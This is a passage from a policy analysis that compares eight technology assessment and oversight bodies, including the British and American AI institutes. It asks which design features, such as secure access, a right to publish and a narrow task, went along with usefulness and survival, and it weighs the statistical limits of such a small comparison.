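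State officials enforce these laws and CAISI has no authority under them, but its work could still affect how they are applied. California makes developers explain how their frameworks use national and international standards, so CAISI's voluntary guidance could become part of a document that binds them. Auditors in Illinois will need an accepted method for judging the quality of a developer's tests, and few public bodies besides CAISI and its British counterpart have published one. If the auditors adopt CAISI's method, CAISI will have shaped how Illinois enforces its law, though neither legislature planned this.

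## Which design features went with usefulness

A legislature that founds an oversight agency can choose many of its features in advance, although some effects, like CAISI's influence on auditors in Illinois, are unplanned. The legislature can require ministers to answer the agency's reports, give the agency a legal right to see models, or pay for technical staff. Eight past and existing bodies give a rough idea of which choices have gone with good results, but the evidence is weak.

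### Eight bodies side by side

The comparison covers OTA, the RAC together with the local biosafety committees (IBCs), the British and American AI institutes, the two accident boards (NTSB and CSB), Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority for embryo research (VLA) and the US Bureau of Mines. Each entry describes a body while it had no enforcement power. The Bureau of Mines entry covers the years before 1941, when its inspectors still needed permission to enter a mine.

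The feature "someone must ask or reply" means that other people have to request the body's work, submit projects to it or answer its findings. Access is secure if the people under study can't withdraw it at will. A right to publish counts only if it doesn't depend on a minister or a company. A task is narrow and checkable if an outsider can tell whether the body has done it. A partner able to act is a public authority that can already impose changes when the findings arrive.

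Usefulness is "high" if at least one finding clearly shaped a rule or spending decision for a whole field or programme, and "some" if the known effects are smaller or less certain. Survival is "good" if the body has so far kept the staff, leaders and money it needs, or kept them until it gained powers or another body took over. A feature matches usefulness when a body with a "yes" for that feature is rated "high", or a body with a "no" is rated "some".

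| | OTA | RAC and IBCs | UK AISI | CAISI | NTSB | CSB | VLA | Bureau of Mines | Matches with usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must ask or reply | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 of 8 |
| Secure access | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 of 8 |
| Right to publish | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6 of 8 |
| Protected budget and appointments | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | 3 of 8 |
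| In-house technical staff | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 8 |
| Narrow, checkable task | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 of 8 |
| Partner able to act | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 of 8 |
| **Usefulness** | High | High | Some | Some | High | Some | High | High | |
| **Survival** | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Good | |

The reasons for the ratings are as follows.

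| Body | Usefulness | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| OTA | Congress worked from its options on a $1 billion computer plan | Congress closed it while committees still wanted studies |
| RAC and IBCs | NIH rewrote laboratory rules on RAC's advice, though many IBCs did little | RAC lasted until the FDA was judging gene therapy by itself |
| UK AISI | It reports flaws to developers, but few of the repairs are public | It has over 100 technical staff and regained its access to models |
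| CAISI | OpenAI fixed two flaws it found, but little else is public | It has little money and no permanent director |
| NTSB | The Transportation Secretary acted at once on its warning about helicopters | It has four of its five board members |
| CSB | Companies usually take its advice, but often at only one plant | It has two of its five members, and the White House wants to close it |
| VLA | Its successor's first code largely kept its limit on embryos per treatment | It lasted until a statutory authority replaced it |
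| Bureau of Mines | Its rock dust research became a legal standard | It worked for 31 years before gaining its first powers |

Several of these ratings are debatable. OTA's admirers would rate its usefulness far above the others. In the 1995 debate on closing it, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley said its study of the computer plan had saved $368 million. He also credited its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with helping to save $60 billion (Graves and Schuman, 2020, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*). The larger sum would have funded OTA at its final budget for about 2,700 years, but the figure comes from a senator trying to save the agency, and the decision behind those savings had many causes.

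The British institute may soon deserve a higher rating for usefulness. On 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament how the government was responding to a summer of AI incidents. He cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Six weeks later, ministers tabled their clause on AI companies. If the finding turns out to have helped persuade them, the rating would be high.

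CAISI's rating could rise too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI released a test in October meant to help federal agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. The test will count as useful knowledge once an agency bases a decision on it.

### Clients, access and partners

A rule that someone must request a study or respond to it should guarantee that somebody reads the findings. This seems to have worked for OTA, which got far more requests than it could accept, and for the NTSB, whose recommendations the Transportation Secretary must answer. But the requests that OTA accepted came from a small circle. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) reports that OTA's board approved virtually every request from its own members, and that about a quarter of the studies went to committees those members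 chaired. OTA's readers were attentive, but there were too few of them to prevent its closure.

The Bureau of Mines is the strongest evidence that an agency can be useful even if nobody is required to respond to it. Mine owners didn't have to answer the Bureau, but its remedy for coal dust became law. OSHA, by contrast, was legally required to reply to the Chemical Safety Board, but it missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

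Secure access, which the accident boards have and the AI institutes lack, should let staff criticise a company without worrying that it will shut them out. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that American officials asked developers to keep new models from the British institute's testers, and that one official gave the reason that "they're American companies". No agreement between the institute and a developer could have resolved that objection.

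The VLA did well without a guaranteed right of access. Any fertility clinic could have turned its inspectors away, but most wanted protection from another bill like Enoch Powell's. Voluntary access may therefore be reliable as long as those being inspected fear the alternative more than inspection. This was not true of AI developers in 2026.

A partner able to act is the feature with the clearest rationale, since somebody has to turn a finding into a change. The NTSB has the FAA, and the RAC had NIH and its grants. ABC News gives the example of America's road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the standards itself. The Bureau of Mines is again the main counterexample, because no federal official could make an owner spread rock dust until 1952. It is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because a yes-or-no rating of usefulness ignores the delay. The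 bureau's knowledge survived until a partner appeared, but in the meantime miners kept dying in explosions that the bureau knew how to limit.

CAISI is hard to classify because its parent department can impose export controls. It gets a "no" because nobody outside the government knows whether its findings have influenced those controls.

In the table, OTA, the RAC and both accident boards had all three of these features, and the other four bodies had none. So we can't tell from the comparison whether the reply, the access or the partner matters most. A legislature that could adopt only one would have to choose by reasoning about how each works.

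### Publication, protection, staff and scope

The right to publish lets findings reach people the staff have never met and stops an official from suppressing them. It went with usefulness in six cases. The CSB is the clearest exception, because it can publish whatever it wants about OSHA, but OSHA can ignore it for ten years.

Publishing freely doesn't protect an agency from closure either. OTA published freely and had a bipartisan board, but Congress still closed it. In April 1995 David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told a congressional committee that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. According to Graves and Schuman, he wanted Congress to abolish it anyway, because cutting one of its own agencies would give Republicans the moral authority to cut the rest of the government. OTA could not have answered that argument by writing better reports.

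None of the eight bodies had both a protected budget and protected appointments, though some had partial protection. OTA's board was split equally between the parties, and members of the accident boards serve fixed terms, but Congress votes on the accident boards' funding each year. In Britain, ministers control both budgets and appointments. When Jade Leung became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also named her security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. The second post may give the institute more influence, but it also ties one of its leaders more closely to the government.

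A feature that none of these bodies had can't explain why some did better than others. The closest evidence is the contrast between the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The White House has tried to close the CSB, and Congress has so far kept it going. OTA belonged to Congress, so when the new majority turned against it, no other part of government had much reason to defend it. Splitting control between two branches of government may therefore protect a body better than any rule about appointments, but that is a guess from two cases.

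In-house technical staff should let a body check claims for itself, but in the table this feature looks slightly harmful. The RAC and the VLA relied mostly on members with other jobs and rate high, while both AI institutes and the CSB have full-time experts and rate lower. This comparison is not a good reason for the British institute to dismiss its engineers. Part-time scientists could inspect a clinic or read a proposal, but nobody can spend two weeks probing a frontier model alongside another job. The AI institutes also rate lower partly because they are young, which is unrelated to their having staff.

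A narrow, checkable task matches both usefulness and survival in six of eight cases, which no other feature does. The NTSB has to explain why a particular train crashed, and if it gets the answer wrong, manufacturers and unions with their own experts will say so. A body with a narrow task also makes fewer enemies. OTA is the best counterexample on usefulness, because it would study any technology and still helped Congress with a big decision. The CSB is a counterexample on both usefulness and survival, since its task is about as narrow as the NTSB's.

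An AI institute's task would be checkable if the legislature told it to test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons before release, and to publish how many flaws the developer fixed within 90 days, rather than to "make AI safe." The drawback is that the legislature might leave out the next serious risk.

### What eight cases can prove

If a feature is unrelated to usefulness and a coin flip decides whether each of the eight bodies has it, there are 256 equally likely patterns. One matches the usefulness ratings in all eight cases, and eight match in exactly seven. Another nine fit equally well in the opposite direction, making the feature look harmful. An unrelated feature therefore has an 18/256 chance, or about 7%, of fitting at least seven of the eight cases in either direction.

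That might seem low enough to make seven matches fairly convincing. But a researcher usually tries many features. If ten independent features are all meaningless, the chance that at least one does this well is

1 − (1 − 18/256)¹⁰ ≈ 52%

No feature in the table does even this well. The best two match usefulness in six cases. A coin flip would match or mismatch usefulness in at least six cases about 29% of the time, and at least one of seven independent, meaningless features would do so about 91% of the time. Three of the real features share a pattern, so they are not independent and the exact figure is somewhat lower. Still, chance could easily have produced any of the patterns in the table.

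An author could, carelessly or deliberately, make the results look much better with small changes to the ratings, without writing anything false. If the CSB were judged by its adoption rate, its usefulness could be rated high, and the right to publish and the narrow task would then each match in seven cases. The Bureau of Mines published a great deal, but it did so as part of a government department, so it gets a "no" for having a *right* to publish, as the British AI institute does. Changing only the bureau's entry to "yes" would also bring publication up to seven matches. Changing both entries, as consistency requires, would leave it at six.

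Hindsight makes this worse, because whoever rates the features already knows how each case turned out. The bureau's task looks narrow partly because people remember its work on rock dust and forget that it also worked to increase the industry's output.

The choice of cases is also a problem. People write histories of OTA because it had admirers, and of the Bureau of Mines because explosions killed hundreds of miners. Many other advisory bodies have published a few reports and closed with little notice. If most of them also had a narrow task and a right to publish, those features would deserve much less credit. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is closer to that kind of case. It came out of the same period and department as the AI Security Institute, but few people outside the field have heard of it.

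The bodies also differ greatly in age. Rock dusting became a federal requirement 42 years after the Bureau of Mines opened. Someone rating the bureau's usefulness in 1913, when it was as old as the British AI institute is now, would probably have given it "some" at best.

More cases would help a lot. Among 20 bodies, a feature unrelated to usefulness would line up with either usefulness or its absence in at least 18 cases only about once in 2,500 tries. AI institutes alone can't supply enough independent cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, but Britain helped to set up many of them, so they are partly copies of one design. The technology assessment offices that national parliaments have founded since the 1970s would make a better sample, although OTA inspired some of those as well.

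### How published design advice compares

Most published advice on designing these bodies rests on interviews and the history of OTA. The advice may still be right, but readers should know which recommendations come from comparing bodies and which come from the judgement of experienced people.

Miesen and Manley (2021), in *Building a 21st Century Congress*, name four "pillars" of good technology assessment: strong governance, attention to what users need, expertise from inside and outside government, and policy options instead of answers. Their research project drew on more than 200 people, including members of Congress and their staff. It is good evidence of what those people want but weaker evidence of what works, because the pillars describe the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) fairly well, and OTA closed. OTA was probably weakest on attention to users, since most members couldn't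 commission anything from it.

The advice to offer options instead of answers also conflicts with the accident boards' experience. The NTSB tells recipients exactly what to change, and they usually do it. The difference may be that legislators disagree about how much to spend on missile defence and resent an adviser who chooses for them, while almost everyone agrees that trains should stop before the end of the track. An AI institute faces both kinds of question, so it could reasonably recommend that a developer fix a flaw while giving Parliament options on how much risk to accept.

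Tudor and Warner make more use of comparison, at least in diagnosing the problem. They argue that Congress has plenty of expertise but has lost its "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and apply it. They note that House hearings fell from about 6,000 a year in the 1970s to about 2,000 in 2014, and that around 40% of major legislation in the Congress of 2013–14 bypassed the committees. They also review the existing support agencies and find that only 14 of GAO's 633 reports in 2018 were explicitly about science and technology. They propose a new Congressional Futures Office that would serve many members and give quick help with draft bills, but this proposal rests on judgement because nobody has tried it.

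This diagnosis suggests adding an eighth feature to the table, whether the client has enough staff to use the advice. OTA's former clients have lost many staff. Graves and Schuman report that the House science committee went from 92 staff in 1994 to 51 in 2016. Even a perfectly designed adviser to that committee might achieve less today than OTA did.

Graves and Schuman also want a new office to work faster and to serve ordinary members, and say it needs support from party leaders, committee leaders, committee members, the rank and file and the public. Serving ordinary members has the best comparative support of all the advice on technology assessment, because Congress closed OTA but kept the Congressional Research Service, which answers any member. But this compares only two agencies, which differed in many other ways. Graves and Schuman would have GAO do most of the work alongside a small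 new office for emerging technologies, while Tudor and Warner think the debate between reviving OTA and expanding GAO misses the problem.

Advice on AI oversight bodies rests on even less evidence. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposes local committees to review AI research, modelled mainly on the IBCs, of which 1,362 were registered with NIH that September. Jordan compares how committees for biosafety, human subjects and animal research are set up and borrows features from each, but does not compare their results. Hammond's survey of IBC minutes suggests that an institution can copy the structure exactly and still have a committee that never meets. Anyone adopting the proposal should also require committees to publish their minutes, and set a penalty small enough that institutions believe it would be imposed.

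The Federation of American Scientists wants to separate the people who set the standard for dangerous models from those who check models against it. It points to the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors do the checking and agencies make the final decision. The NTSB, which is independent of the department whose agencies it criticises, offers some further support. The Federation's separate proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), recommends a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because companies currently either test their own models or choose who does. None of the eight bodies compared here paid independent testers on the proposed scale, so they provide no evidence on whether the proposal would work.

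Many people also recommend a statutory footing, which bills in Congress would provide. The House science committee advanced one on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish an AI centre within NIST in 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026). A Senate bill would let NIST hire critical technical experts through 2035 and have outside auditors examine the work, while leaving most testing voluntary, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

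The record only partly supports this advice. A founding law protects a body much better from ministers than from the legislators who set its budget. A statute would have made it harder for a secretary to rename CAISI and change its purpose in a single announcement, but OTA had a statute and was still shut down. The VLA did its job without one.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts the lack of a legal right to see models second on its list of gaps. The autumn interruption supports the committee's worry, but it is one episode and a foreign government caused it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the same events that the AI Security Institute should instead rely less on early access and do more work that others cannot cut off, such as improving its testing software, helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify what AI agents do.

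Their examples of past success are good, particularly the software, but the plan goes against the modest evidence for giving an agency a narrow task. They recognize this risk and warn the institute not to overstretch its staff by funding research or running AI projects for the public sector. Helping to build an industry would still add a lot to its work of testing models, and the institute would be judging AI companies' safety while promoting British firms that hope to sell tests to those companies. The Bureau of Mines had a similar conflict between its jobs.
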